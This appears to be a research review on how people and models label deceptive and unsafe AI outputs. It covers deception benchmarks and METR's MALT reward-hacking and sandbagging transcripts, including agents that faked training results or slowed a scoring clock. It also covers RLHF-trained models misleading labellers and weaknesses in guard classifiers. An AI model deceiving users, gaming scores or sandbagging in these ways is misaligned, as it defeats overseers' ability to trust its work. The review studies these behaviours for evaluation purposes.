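Even when researchers have trained a model to deceive, they may not know whether its outputs are deceptive, because ordinary fine-tuning rewards particular outputs and may produce only a reflex like the one triggered by Alice's name. A more ambitious method is to train a model on invented documents that treat a false claim as fact, so that it comes to believe the claim, and then train it to lie about that belief. The researchers then need to check that the model holds the belief, which is the original problem again. Smith and colleagues cite a study in which the method sometimes failed to implant the belief, especially when the claim was implausible. Checking is harder still if the model has learned to hide what it believes.

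The last option is to ignore intent and label how the reply handles the facts. *DECOR* (Cai, Yeh and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to split a prompt's background information into single facts and weight each by its importance to the task. The model then scores whether the reply leaves out, distorts, avoids or obscures each fact. This method needs only the text, and it can catch a misleading reply in which every sentence is true. But it can give a careless omission the same score as a deliberate one.

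### One transcript under different definitions

In *SWE-DeceptionBench*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested seven models on software engineering tasks. One of their transcripts shows how much the definition of deception matters. They asked GPT-5.5 to write a test plan for an approval system that was about to be released. The team had three working days, 20 test accounts and 50 test records. The user wanted proof that the system had no defects and a guarantee that nothing would break in the next 12 months, neither of which any amount of testing could provide.

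When the prompt put no pressure on the model, GPT-5.5 said so. When the prompt added pressure to deliver, it defined a "zero-defect launch" as one with no open blocking defects within the scope of the current tests. It concluded that the system met this standard, and did not make clear that the standard was different from the one the user had asked for. The label for this second reply depends on the rule:

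| A reply is deceptive if... | What the labeller needs | Label |
|---|---|---|
| it leaves the reader with a false impression | the request and the reply | deceptive |
| it states something the model believes is false | the model's belief about each statement | not deceptive, if the model believes that the system meets the narrower standard |
| the model recognised that the request was impossible but presented it as achievable | the request, the reply and the reasoning | deceptive if the reasoning shows that it recognised the problem; otherwise a capability failure |
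| the model was trying to cause a false belief in order to achieve something | its behaviour in altered scenarios | undecided |

Liu and colleagues use the third rule and present the reply as deceptive. The reply to the prompt without pressure shows that GPT-5.5 could recognise the problem, but not that it did so in the second conversation. To judge whether it did, a labeller has to rely on the model's reasoning.

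The effect of pressure also doesn't settle whether the deception was strategic. Across all the impossible requests, GPT-5.5's rate of deceptive replies rose from 2.5% without pressure to 55% with it. It may have been misleading demanding users to satisfy them, or training may have taught it to find some way of saying yes when a user insists. A researcher could test this by adding to the prompt that the user knows testing can't prove the absence of defects and will check every definition. If GPT-5.5 still swapped the standard, that would suggest a habit. If it stopped only when the swap was bound to fail, the case for strategic deception would be stronger.

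### How well labellers agree under written criteria

Three studies from 2026 had people label deception by language models. All three report high agreement, but each used a different definition.

Cai and colleagues had the model DeepSeek-R1 answer 600 scenarios from DeceptionBench, a set of prompts that use incentives or pressure to encourage deception. The scenarios covered five domains, with 120 in each. Each answer contained a thought, which the model was asked to write, and a response. Two experts in deception by language models independently labelled both parts, using written criteria that covered inventing facts, concealing important ones and being deliberately vague. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.870 for the thoughts and 0.836 for the responses.

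Agreement on responses was much lower in education, with a kappa of 0.554. The experts disagreed on about 26 of the 120 education responses, compared with about 23 of the 480 in the other four domains combined. Cai and colleagues say it was difficult to distinguish strategic vagueness from the simplification that teachers use. The distinction depends on intent, since a teacher and a deceiver might leave out the same fact for different reasons. Written criteria can therefore help labellers a great deal without settling the cases where purpose matters most.

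The experts settled all 86 of their disagreements by discussion, and Cai and colleagues used the results as reference labels. These labels record the two experts' agreed judgments and don't show what DeepSeek-R1 was trying to do. Many of the scenarios involve role-play. In one, the user asks the model, as a celebrity's publicist, to write a tweet with a made-up health excuse. The experts labeled both the model's thought and its response deceptive. The tweet would mislead the celebrity's fans, but the model was openly doing what the user asked, and Smith and colleagues would question whether it intended to deceive anyone.

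Liu and colleagues used two definitions of deception. For impossible requests, like the one for the test plan, labellers mainly used the model's thought to decide whether it had recognised the problem. For requests to mislead someone else, such as a request for a false deployment report, they looked only at whether the final answer gave substantial help, which Liu and colleagues call "passive deception". Two researchers independently labelled 50 replies of each type. They initially agreed on 92% of the replies to impossible requests and 90% of the replies to requests to mislead, and a third researcher settled the rest.

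Agreement was no higher for the requests that didn't require labellers to interpret any reasoning. With only 50 replies of each type, the difference is a single reply, and the 95% confidence interval for the 92% runs from about 81% to 97%. The two figures also measure different skills. In the second type of request, the user has already stated the deceptive purpose, so the labeller only has to judge whether the model helped, which is closer to labelling harmful content than to working out a model's intentions.

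For impossible requests, the accuracy of a label depends on whether the model's thought reflects how it reached its answer. If a model recognised the problem but left it out of the thought, both researchers could wrongly label the reply a capability failure. Liu and colleagues found that, without added incentives, 50% of replies to these requests were deceptive and only 2% were capability failures, but these figures depend on the same assumption about the thought.

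Asad and colleagues recruited 22 students to label a model's replies as deceptive, non-deceptive or unclear, based on the prompt, the model's reasoning and its final reply. The researchers told the students to label a reply deceptive if it left the reader with a misleading or incorrect impression, and not to infer intent. They compared the students' majority label for each reply with the label from a monitor, GPT-5-Nano, which had also seen the reasoning. Taking the majority label as correct, the monitor had a precision of 0.944 and a sensitivity of 0.889 for deceptive replies, which gives an F1 score of 0.916.

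There are two reasons to be careful with that score. It excludes items that people labelled "unclear", which are likely to be the hardest. It also comes from a sample with a lot of deception: the published rates imply that the students called about 69% of the remaining replies deceptive, and that the monitor's specificity was 0.886. If only 5% of replies were deceptive, a monitor with the same sensitivity and specificity would have a precision of about 29%.

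The third reason is that the students and the monitor used different definitions of deception. The monitor was instructed to require evidence of deliberate misleading, and to return "none" if an honest mistake was a plausible explanation. The students were not supposed to consider intent. The high agreement between them suggests that the two definitions gave the same label for most of these replies, or that the monitor applied a looser rule than its instructions specified.

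Another result in the same study fits the second explanation. Asad and colleagues gave the monitor's instructions to three other model judges and had all four label 600 replies. The monitor's kappa with the others ranged from 0.39 to 0.63. Two of the others, GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, had a kappa of 0.80 with each other. Asad and colleagues describe the monitor's deception rates as upper bounds relative to stricter judges. The students labelled a different sample, so this result is only suggestive. Nobody has true labels for the 600 replies, so the comparison can't show which judge was right.

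### Reward hacking and sandbagging

Some kinds of deceptive behaviour leave clearer evidence. METR, which tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, published MALT, a dataset of 10,919 transcripts of agents working on software and research tasks. Its labels mostly concern reward hacking, in which a model gets a good score by breaking or ignoring the task's rules, and sandbagging, in which it deliberately underperforms.

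Reward hacking is usually visible in what the agent does. One agent had to make a training script run faster without skipping the training, but it linked to the original model's files and presented them as the newly trained model. Another had to speed up a program and instead slowed down the clock that the scoring script used. A labeller who knows the rules can recognise either case as reward hacking without knowing what the model believed, but would need further evidence to call it deceptive.

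Sandbagging is much harder to label, because a model that fails on purpose can look just like one that lacks the ability. One of MALT's labels is for agents that give up with plenty of resources left, but METR warns that this behaviour can have innocent causes. When METR hid the reasoning from its automated monitors, they got worse at detecting sandbagging but barely changed at detecting reward hacking. METR had few reward-hacking transcripts with visible reasoning, but the result makes sense because an agent's code shows whether it cheated and may not show whether it was trying.

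METR staff and contractors reviewed 2,690 of the transcripts, including every one labelled for problematic behaviour. They found 103 natural examples of reward hacking by looking into unusual scores, searching for words such as "cheating" and "exploit", and using models to classify transcripts. This process would tend to miss hacks that earned a normal-looking score and whose transcripts contained none of the keywords.

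The other 8,229 transcripts are presumed benign, but nobody has checked them thoroughly. From the reviewed transcripts, METR estimates that about 6% of these benign labels are wrong, or roughly 490 transcripts. That is several times the number of natural reward hacks in the whole dataset. Anyone who uses the unreviewed transcripts as honest examples could count a detector's correct detections as false positives. METR avoids this by testing its monitors only on the reviewed transcripts.

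METR found no natural examples of most kinds of sandbagging, so it instructed Claude 3.7 Sonnet to produce them. The model often mentioned in its reasoning that it had been told to sabotage the task, which would have made detection too easy. METR had another model edit these passages, so that "Since I'm supposed to sabotage this task" became "I want to sabotage this task". A check of 100 transcripts found no incorrect edits. The label is correct in that the model did try to sabotage the task, but the edited reasoning presents an instruction as the model's own wish. A detector trained on it may not recognise a model that decides to sandbag for its own reasons. METR says that good results on MALT are neither necessary nor sufficient for detecting real risks.

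### How well people detect lies

People are poor at detecting each other's lies. In *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (2006), Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo combined results from 206 documents and more than 24,000 judges, who had to tell lies from truths in real time without training or special aids. The judges were right 54% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing. They correctly identified 47% of the lies and 61% of the truths.

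Later research suggests that the judges did badly partly because they had so little information. In *Content in Context Improves Deception Detection Accuracy* (Blair, Levine and Shaw, 2010), people given background knowledge to compare with what a speaker said averaged 75% accuracy, compared with 57% for people without it.

The second result is probably more relevant to AI. Someone labelling a model's output usually has the prompt and may also have its reasoning, test results and logs, so they can check claims against evidence. They also have no voice or face to misread, but tone may still sway them. Asad and colleagues showed people pairs of replies that the monitor had flagged as deceptive and asked which was more likely to influence their thinking or decision. In 37 of the 47 cases that weren't ties, people chose the reply that the model had said it could defend more firmly. The participants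 weren't trying to spot deception, but the result suggests that labellers should check confident replies as carefully as hesitant ones.

The 54% also can't be compared directly with the agreement figures for AI outputs. In a typical lie-detection experiment, the researchers know who lied because they told some of the speakers to lie, so they can count how often the judges were right. Telling a model to lie doesn't establish in the same way that it lied, because the model may treat the instruction as a role to play. When a model misleads someone without being told to, researchers have only the labellers' judgements and the substitutes for intent, and can't yet say how often those labels are correct.

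## How accurately people recognise unsafe outputs

Unsafe content is usually easier to label than deception. But measuring how accurately people label it still requires reference labels that are more accurate than the labellers' own, and these rarely exist. Most studies instead report how often people agree with each other or with some other set of labels.

Three studies from 2026 show which cases crowd workers, trained students and psychiatrists each found hard to label. The results can't show which group is best, because each group labelled different material under a different guideline.

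### Clear cases and boundary cases

Crowd workers do fairly well when they have a specific rule and a clear case. In *BABELSAFE*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a safety benchmark in 13 language settings, using a language model to extract its rules from regulatory sources such as the EU AI Act. To check the benchmark's labels, they had ten people label each of 1,040 sampled items. The workers were recruited through Prolific, paid $12 an hour, and spoke the item's language as a first or main language. They saw each item with the relevant rule and decided whether the item broke it.

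| Type of item | Workers' labels that matched the benchmark |
|---|---|
| Simple requests | 88.1% |
| Requests rewritten to fit a plausible professional setting | 82.8% |
| Rewritten requests with text added to fool a guard classifier | 82.8% |
| Model responses | 72.6% |
| Average | 81.6% |

The responses were the hardest because Zhao and colleagues built them to fall near the boundary of the rules. The unsafe ones avoid openly malicious language. The safe ones don't refuse, because the researchers prompted the model not to use phrases such as "I cannot" and to engage with the request, then steer towards something harmless. A labeller who assumes that refusals are safe and that helpful answers to dangerous questions are unsafe would label many ordinary chatbot replies correctly, but would often be wrong about these responses.

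The 72.6% measures how often workers agreed with labels from language models, so it is not an accuracy figure. Five models labelled each item, and Zhao and colleagues kept it only if at least four agreed. This probably removed many of the hardest items, which would raise the workers' score. But if the models misread the rule in the same way, a worker who understood it would be marked wrong.

Some of the rules also concern how companies build and sell AI systems, which few crowd workers know much about. Zhao and colleagues paid legal professionals $30 an hour to check the extracted rules against the regulations. These professionals didn't label the items, so the study doesn't show whether their labels would have matched the benchmark more often than the crowd workers' did.

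Taking the majority label of the ten workers raised the match rate on responses from 72.6% to 82.7%. If each worker's label had an independent 72.6% chance of matching on every response, the majority label would have matched on about 89%. The shortfall suggests that mismatches cluster on certain responses, where most workers applied the rule differently from the models. Adding more workers would not change the majority label on those responses.

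Training a small group doesn't remove this difficulty. In *Paved with True Intents*, Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues (2026) had six university students relabel difficult prompts from an existing safety dataset, WildGuardMix. The students had taken courses in language processing, and all labelled the same 30 practice prompts before the guideline was final. The resulting dataset, AIMS, labels users' requests rather than model outputs, but many of the problems are the same. For example, one prompt casts the model as a sharpshooter in a dystopian future and then asks for tips on aiming in a video game. The request is harmless, but its violent language makes it look dangerous.

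Ferrao and colleagues give two accounts of how they chose their prompts. In the main text, they write that an ensemble of three classifiers rated the prompts as borderline, with a probability of harm between 0.35 and 0.65 for each. In an appendix, they write that the prompts came from the errors of a strong guard model. Either way, the prompts were harder than typical ones.

Students who labelled the same prompts as harmful or safe agreed with a kappa of 0.55. If about half of the labels were "harmful", they agreed on roughly 78% of the prompts. Ferrao and colleagues had already removed 11.4% of the annotations, mostly because a student had flagged the prompt as nonsensical, repeated or too ambiguous to label. Agreement would probably have been lower if they had kept the ambiguous prompts.

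The students' labels differed from the original ones on 27.5% of prompts. Many of the changes involved adversarial prompts, which hide a harmful aim behind a story or an innocent purpose. The students relabelled 18.7% of these from safe to harmful, compared with 7.0% of the other prompts.

Ferrao and colleagues trained the same classifier on each set of labels to find out which set was more useful. Its mean F1 on held-out data was 0.800 with the original labels and 0.811 with the students' labels. This is only weak evidence in favour of the students' labels. The study's 95% intervals for two other classifiers extend about 0.012 on each side, so a difference of 0.011 could be chance. The labels on the test data may also contain errors.

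Mean F1 rose again, to 0.822, when the training data included the students' one-sentence descriptions of what each user wanted. These descriptions can also help a reviewer find the cause of a mistake. If a student wrote that the sharpshooter prompt asks how to shoot people, the reviewer would know that the student had misread the request and that changing the safety rule wouldn't help.

### Three psychiatrists and 360 replies

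Specialists can disagree a great deal about boundary cases. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three certified psychiatrists rated 360 replies to invented messages about mental health. GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2 each wrote 90 of the replies. The messages varied in how severe the symptoms were and how directly the user described them.

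The psychiatrists used a shared rubric with eight factors, each on a five-point scale with written descriptions. Two factors covered the severity and likelihood of harm, and the other six covered quality. In a 90-minute calibration session, the psychiatrists reviewed the scales, rated practice examples and discussed their differences. They then rated every reply independently, without knowing which model had written it.

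| Factor | ICC for a single rater | Krippendorff's alpha |
|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and ethical disclaimers | 0.087 | −0.203 |
| Likelihood of potential harm | 0.161 | −0.014 |
| Severity of potential harm | 0.186 | −0.001 |
| Correctness | 0.204 | 0.067 |
| Empathy and validation | 0.204 | −0.024 |
| Relevance | 0.256 | 0.062 |
| Actionability and encouragement | 0.274 | 0.131 |
| Active listening | 0.295 | 0.209 |

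An ICC of 0.087 means that only about 9% of the variation in scores came from real differences between the replies. Jafari and colleagues treat anything below 0.40 as poor. Averaging all three psychiatrists' scores raised the ICCs, but the highest was still only 0.556.

Jafari and colleagues report that psychiatrists disagreed most about suicide and self-harm, but their table shows slightly more disagreement about replies that risked reinforcing hallucinations. Ratings differed from their average by 0.602 points for hallucinations, 0.598 for replies that risked supporting suicidal thoughts, 0.566 for self-harm and 0.461, the lowest figure, for ADHD. The gap between suicide and ADHD is statistically significant but only 0.137 of a point on a five-point scale. The psychiatrists disagreed substantially about every kind of risk, and somewhat more where a mistake could be fatal.

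The safety experts in *Beyond Binary Labels*, by contrast, almost always agreed, but they were applying category definitions rather than scoring degrees of empathy or harm. Psychiatrists also disagree about patients they have examined. Jafari and colleagues cite field trials of a standard diagnostic manual in which agreement (kappa) ranged from 0.20 to 0.78 depending on the diagnosis.

### Whether the psychiatrists disagreed on principle

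Jafari and colleagues argue that the psychiatrists disagreed because they applied different clinical philosophies, and that more calibration would not have resolved this. They interviewed each psychiatrist for 45 to 60 minutes after the ratings were complete. Expert A first considered whether a reply could hurt someone. Expert B cared most about whether it would encourage the person to seek help, since someone who gets a cold but safe answer may close the chat and not try again. Expert C emphasised cultural context and wanted replies to be explicit about the limits of AI.

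These interviews explain the ratings for boundaries. Expert C gave 332 of the 360 replies a score of 2, and said that a high score required the reply to remind the user that it came from an AI, not a professional. Expert A accepted a reply if it suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy. Both standards are reasonable, but they would produce very different scores.

The statistics support the claim less than Jafari and colleagues suggest. They point out that Expert C gave a 2 for boundaries in 96% of the cases where Expert A gave a 4. But Expert C gave a 2 to 92% of all replies, so the 96% adds little evidence. Alpha was negative mainly because the psychiatrists used different parts of the scale. Jafari and colleagues interpret it as meaning that when one psychiatrist scored a reply high, the others scored it low, but the ICC for the same factor is slightly above zero, so the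 scores had a weak tendency to rise and fall together.

The harm scores are harder to interpret because Jafari and colleagues define 5 as the best score on every factor, but treat a high harm score as meaning more harm in their results. Expert C gave the highest harm scores, averaging 4.73 for severity and 4.78 for likelihood, and the lowest quality scores. Jafari and colleagues consider this coherent because they take it to mean that Expert C found the replies both more dangerous and less helpful than the other psychiatrists did. If 5 was the best score, Expert C found them the least dangerous, and this argument fails. Averages this close to 5 also leave little variation in the scores, which lowers the ICC, so the low reliability on harm may partly be the same effect that lowers kappa when a category is rare.

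Each psychiatrist rated each reply only once, as Jafari and colleagues acknowledge, so the study can't measure how consistent each one was. A psychiatrist applying a firm principle should give the same reply about the same score a month later, but one who is tired or unsure what a 3 means might not. With three raters and no repeat ratings, the study can't separate lasting differences in judgement between raters from inconsistency within each rater. The interviews don't resolve this, because people can give a sensible account of their standards and still apply them unevenly.

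The psychiatrists also may not always have scored the factors separately. Scores for the severity and likelihood of harm correlated at 0.914, and Expert B's scores for empathy and boundaries correlated at 0.901. Scoring each reply on an overall impression would produce this pattern.

Some of the disagreement may have arisen because the raters didn't know who the user was. Expert B said that rating a reply meant imagining who would receive it, and that another rater might imagine someone else. A reply could suit an adult with a therapist but be dangerous for an isolated teenager. Describing the user to raters might reduce this kind of disagreement, even if their philosophies stayed the same.

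A developer may be able to settle even a principled disagreement by setting a rule. For example, it could decide whether every reply about mental health must state that it comes from an AI, and Expert A and Expert C could both apply that rule even if they disagreed with it. Jafari and colleagues object that settling such cases would require an expert to abandon a clinical philosophy, and that long discussions might produce conformity instead of independent judgement. This objection is a good one if the purpose is to find out what psychiatrists think, but it has less force if the developer wants to know whether replies follow its own policy.

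### Persuasive outputs

A labeller who can't check a claim has to judge it by how it reads, so a fluent, well-argued mistake can pass as a good answer. This can affect any safety label that depends on whether the content is correct, such as a label on medical advice or on code that may contain a security flaw.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) makes such mistakes harder to catch. RLHF trains a model to produce outputs that people rate highly, usually with an automatic score in place of human ratings. They trained two small models this way, one to answer questions about long stories and one to write programs. For the story questions, they tried both a score based on people's judgements of similar answers and a general score based on chatbot users' preferences.

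They recruited 35 experienced readers, including teachers and editors, and 10 students with experience in Python. The readers had three minutes to decide which of two answers was correct, after seeing the story and the model's argument for one of them. The programmers had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests. The table shows how often they caught wrong outputs:

| Task | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
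|---|---|---|
| Reading, score based on similar answers | 59.0% | 34.9% |
| Reading, general score | 53.3% | 29.8% |
| Programming | 70.4% | 52.1% |

RLHF barely changed how often the models were correct. With the first reading score, people misjudged 58.5% of the trained model's answers, more than the 50% expected from random guessing.

The labellers made an effort. The readers used nearly all of their three minutes, and the programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the original model's. But the trained model invented more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers than the original model did. Its faulty programs were also harder to read, so the programmers relied on tests, and these programs could pass all of the three to five tests each programmer wrote.

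These labellers had relevant skills but little time. The stories averaged about 5,000 tokens (word fragments), far too much to read carefully in three minutes. Wen and colleagues didn't vary the labellers' expertise, so the experiment doesn't show how people with less knowledge would do. Such people would probably be at least as vulnerable, with fewer ways to check an argument.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later questioned the training half of the experiment in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*. They inspected the code and found that the model being trained on the reading task was given only the beginning of each story. They estimated that 86 to 88% of the shortened stories didn't contain enough information to answer the question. The reward model, which produced the score, was given none of the story. The trained model therefore had little chance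 to learn correct answers, but it could learn to sound convincing.

Chandna and colleagues reran the reading task with the general score, restoring the full stories and using a newer model that reasoned before it answered. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, and they no longer saw the score improve while accuracy fell. They attribute the original result to the missing information. But when they used the shortened stories with the newer model, accuracy stayed near chance and they still didn't see the score improve while accuracy fell. So the missing information can't fully explain the original result, and the change of model or the added reasoning may also have mattered.

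Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the tests on people, and they accept that training on human feedback can reward misleading answers. Their criticism makes the increase in missed errors a poor guide to what ordinary training does, but it applies much less to the figures from before RLHF, when people already accepted between 30 and 47% of wrong outputs.

A team that hires specialists and gives them three minutes per output may therefore gain little. In the reading task, the reference answers came from groups of three to five people with no time limit. For outputs that a careful reader can check against a source, extra time may help more than extra qualifications. Time helps less when the labeller lacks the background to notice a problem, such as a dangerous drug interaction in a reply that seems sensible. Those outputs need a specialist with enough time to check them.

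### Disagreement as error or as information

People who build safety datasets usually treat disagreement between labellers as error. They assume that each item has a correct label, which some labellers miss and a majority vote or an average should recover. The crowd workers' labels for BabelSafe's responses fit this assumption fairly well, since the majority label matched the benchmark more often than individual labels did.

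Other researchers see some of the disagreement between raters as information that a single label would lose. Jafari and colleagues report that in DICES, the public dataset of chatbot conversations, demographic factors systematically predicted differences between the raters' safety labels. If one group consistently considers a reply harmful and another doesn't, the majority label mostly reflects which group had more raters.

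Averaging scores can cause a similar problem. Expert A gave the reply a 4 for boundaries and Expert C gave it a 2. The average is 3, which neither psychiatrist believes the reply deserves, so a model trained on that score would learn a standard that nobody chose.

DICES also shows why a team shouldn't preserve every disagreement. Some raters mistakenly judged the user instead of the chatbot, and their labels shouldn't be kept as a minority perspective. Others reasonably objected to the chatbot changing the subject. A count of votes can't distinguish these two groups, so a team needs the raters' reasons, or at least enough labels from each rater to see what rule they are following.

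Treating disagreement as error makes most sense when the developer has already set the rule and the item contains the facts needed to apply it. For example, a filter that blocks weapon instructions has to make one decision about each reply. Crowd workers may be enough for clear cases of this kind, but trained labellers are better when requests are disguised, and a specialist should check technical claims.

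Keeping labellers' disagreements makes more sense when a developer is still deciding what the rule should be, or when harm depends on who receives the reply. The choice of labellers then affects the answer because it determines whose view of harm counts, and professional qualifications aren't the only relevant kind of knowledge. Jafari and colleagues point out that patients, carers and community health workers may judge a mental-health reply differently from psychiatrists, so a team that asks only psychiatrists may miss those judgements.

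Jafari and colleagues recommend asking experts to state their clinical approach before they start rating, and storing that approach with each rating. Developers could then train or test a model against a chosen standard instead of an average. But the study identified the three approaches only afterwards, through interviews, so it doesn't show whether a stated approach would predict someone's ratings. Jafari and colleagues also suggest sending replies that experts disagree on to human review or handling them more cautiously. This is sensible for suicide and self-harm even if some of the disagreement is error, because cases that confuse experts shouldn't be left to an automated filter.

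A dataset may need both treatments. Jafari and colleagues advise measuring reliability for each factor separately and averaging only where it is adequate. None of the eight factors in their study would qualify for averaging under their threshold of 0.40 for a single rater. Whatever a team decides, it should store every individual label with an anonymous rater code, because a majority label doesn't preserve the original disagreement.

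## How accurately models recognise unsafe outputs

Guard classifiers and model judges both read an output and return a label, but they get their rules from different places.

Developers make a guard classifier by training a language model on labelled outputs until its own labels mostly match the existing ones. Many classifiers also give each output a score between 0 and 1, and whoever runs the classifier chooses the score above which an output counts as unsafe. Nobody writes down the rule the classifier learns, so users can only discover it by testing the classifier.

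A model judge gets its rule from a prompt. In *UDHRBench*, Raad, Morssy and colleagues (2026) had language models judge whether chatbot replies respected the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Their prompt told the judge to act as a human-rights expert and named principles such as dignity and non-discrimination. The judge saw one question and one reply, and returned "aligned" or "misaligned" with a rating from 1 to 9, without writing its reasoning. A team can change the rule by editing the prompt, but the model fills in whatever the prompt doesn't specify, and it may misapply a long guideline.

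### Topic, tone and style

Words about a dangerous topic and an opening apology are both useful for judging whether a reply is safe. They are misleading when a reply refuses but still discusses the dangerous topic, or apologises and then helps with the request.

Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SARSteer*, found that a classifier wrongly flagged some refusals as unsafe when they stayed on the topic of the request. They studied models that respond to spoken requests, and labelled the replies with a small Mistral model that other researchers had trained on human judgements. To check this classifier, people labelled 500 of the replies without seeing its labels, and judged 186 unsafe and 314 safe. The classifier missed 3 of the unsafe replies and wrongly flagged 43 of the safe ones. In all 43, the model being studied had refused and then explained why the request was dangerous, given advice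 on prevention or suggested a legitimate alternative.

Lin and colleagues think the classifier was reacting to words about the topic. That would explain the pattern, but they don't report testing it, for example by rewording the harmless part of each reply. The classifier might instead have learned that any relevant content after a refusal counts as compliance.

Cues can also make a harmful reply look safe. Lin and colleagues counted a reply as a refusal if it contained any phrase from a list. The list includes "I'm sorry" and "I cannot", but also "avoid" and "regret", so a reply explaining how to avoid detection would count as a refusal. A language model is less crude than a phrase list, but it can still give too much weight to how a reply begins. Said and Sani (2025), in *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past*, found that unsafe replies commonly refused and then provided the information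 anyway.

Tone alone can sway a judge. In *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2025), Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant found that adding an apology to the start of a reply shifted judges' preferences by up to 98%. This figure is for preferences between replies, so the effect could be much smaller on a judge that labels one reply at a time.

Style seems to matter less when the replies are ordinary. For *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) had a model rewrite each reply in ten ways, such as more formally, more briefly or with the verdict at the end. Six model judges usually gave the rewritten versions the same safety label. Agreement corrected for chance was much lower, as it often is when nearly every reply gets the same label.

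### Error rates with the wrong denominator

Two of these studies report error rates that look smaller than they are, because they divide by all the items in the sample.

Lin and colleagues report a false negative rate of 0.6%, based on 3 misses in 500 replies. But only 186 of those replies were unsafe, so the classifier missed 1.6% of the unsafe replies, which is still very good. The larger problem is that it flagged 43 of the 314 safe replies (13.7%) as unsafe.

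The correction matters more for Said and Sani, who tested GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 on harmful requests in English and Hausa. A model judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, labelled 1,440 replies, and safety experts checked 270 of them. Said and Sani report that the judge missed 9.6% and wrongly flagged 3.7%, but these are shares of all 270 replies (26 and 10 replies). The other published figures fit a sample of 193 unsafe replies and 77 safe ones, so the judge missed about 13% of the unsafe replies and wrongly flagged about 13% of the safe ones. That second rate is too high to call the judge rarely too strict, as Said and Sani do.

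The same reconstruction gives a kappa of 0.692 between the judge and the experts' reference labels. Said and Sani report exactly this value as the agreement between their two experts. They may have published the judge's agreement with the experts by mistake, which would leave the experts' agreement with each other unknown.

The judge's confidence did not help identify its mistakes. It averaged 0.99 over the whole dataset, but the experts disagreed with the judge on 13% of the replies they checked.

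Said and Sani call their attack success rates lower bounds because the judge missed more unsafe replies than it wrongly flagged safe ones. This holds for the checked sample, where most replies were unsafe. If the error rates stayed the same, the judge would overstate the success rate in samples where most replies were safe.

### Accuracy near chance on flagged outputs

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (March 2026) reports the worst published results for these models. The researchers sent 100 harmful requests to four open-weight models, either as written or through one of four adversarial attacks. The StrongREJECT classifier scored the replies, and people labelled a large sample of the ones it flagged.

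The researchers labelled 2,370 replies themselves, and contractors who had passed a ten-item quiz labelled another 4,272, for a total of 6,642. They rated replies from 1 to 5, and a 3 (partial compliance) or higher counted as harmful. The rating depended on whether the model tried to comply, so instructions that wouldn't work could still count as harmful. When the researchers reviewed 90 of the contractors' assignments, they agreed with 95% of the harmful-or-harmless labels.

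People called 1,437 of the replies (22%) harmful and 5,205 (78%) harmless, so StrongREJECT was wrong about nearly four in five of the replies in this sample. The paper swaps the two percentages and gives 78% as harmful.

The researchers then tested four other judges: Aegis-Guard, JailJudge, Llama Guard 3 and the classifier that comes with HarmBench, the benchmark that supplied the requests. They used 2,746 replies, half of them harmful within each combination of model and attack, so guessing would give an accuracy of 50%. The judges averaged only slightly more than that. (The paper gives the average as both 53% and 57%.)

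Accuracy depended on which model had written the reply. On replies to unaltered requests, HarmBench's classifier was right 45% of the time for Llama 3.1 8B and 58% for Gemma 27B. Moving the cut-off score didn't help much. For replies from Llama 3.1 8B, JailJudge scored a randomly chosen harmful reply above a randomly chosen harmless one 48% to 64% of the time, depending on the attack, compared with the 50% expected from random scores.

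#### Effect on reported success rates

Evaluations usually count an attack as successful if a judge flags any of the replies to a request, so a single false alarm can make a failed attack count as a success. If a judge wrongly flags 6% of harmless replies and its errors are independent, it will flag at least one of 50 harmless replies about 95% of the time.

To correct for this, the researchers multiplied each attack's success rate by the judge's precision. In one comparison, the attack with the highest reported success rate had the lowest rate after correction. A ranking of attacks, or of defences against them, can therefore largely reflect the judge's mistakes.

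The correction is rough because it can only lower a success rate, so it doesn't account for harmful replies the judge missed. It also treats a request with one flagged reply the same as a request with many. At a precision of 22%, five flagged replies would include at least one harmful reply about 71% of the time if the errors were independent. Replies to the same request probably share whatever misled the judge, so the real figure would be lower. The researchers recommend collecting several flagged replies for each request, which should help even if the errors are partly shared.

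They also published a subset of 41 of the 100 requests, on which the judges' average accuracy was 70%. They chose the subset by ranking the requests by the judges' accuracy, so part of the improvement may be luck. Using only easy requests also leaves out the kinds of harm that judges label least accurately.

#### Why the result is hard to generalise

The near-chance accuracy depends heavily on how the researchers chose the replies. StrongREJECT had already flagged every reply in the test, so it would have scored exactly 50% on the balanced sample, however well it does on ordinary replies. Any judge that makes the same mistakes would also score close to 50%.

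A classifier's measured accuracy can depend heavily on which replies it is tested on. The one Lin and colleagues used correctly labelled 90.8% of their 500 replies. If they had tested it only on equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies drawn from the 226 it flagged as harmful, its accuracy would have been 50%.

Selection only partly explains the other four judges' poor results. A judge that could reliably tell harmful replies from StrongREJECT's false alarms would have done well on this test, and none of the four could. But the test gives little evidence of how they handle plain refusals, most of which StrongREJECT would have rated safe, and it doesn't measure how often they catch harmful replies that StrongREJECT missed.

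Precision also falls when harmful replies are rare. With the error rates Lin and colleagues found, precision would fall to 22% if about 4% of the replies were harmful. StrongREJECT may therefore not have been an unusually bad classifier.

The results may not apply to recent models, because the four judges all date from 2024 and HarmBench's classifier uses Llama 2. Not all the judges used the labellers' definition of harm, either. A classifier built to detect dangerous content could reasonably label as safe a reply that tried to comply but gave no useful information, and the test would count that as an error.

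### Newer judges and other samples

Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026) report a more favourable result in *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal*. They sent harmful requests to four models, with parts of some requests translated into Chinese or Spanish. Two recent models, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Qwen3.8-Flash, judged whether each reply gave useful help with the request. Two people then labelled 185 replies without seeing the judges' labels. The judges matched the final human labels on 178 and 177 replies.

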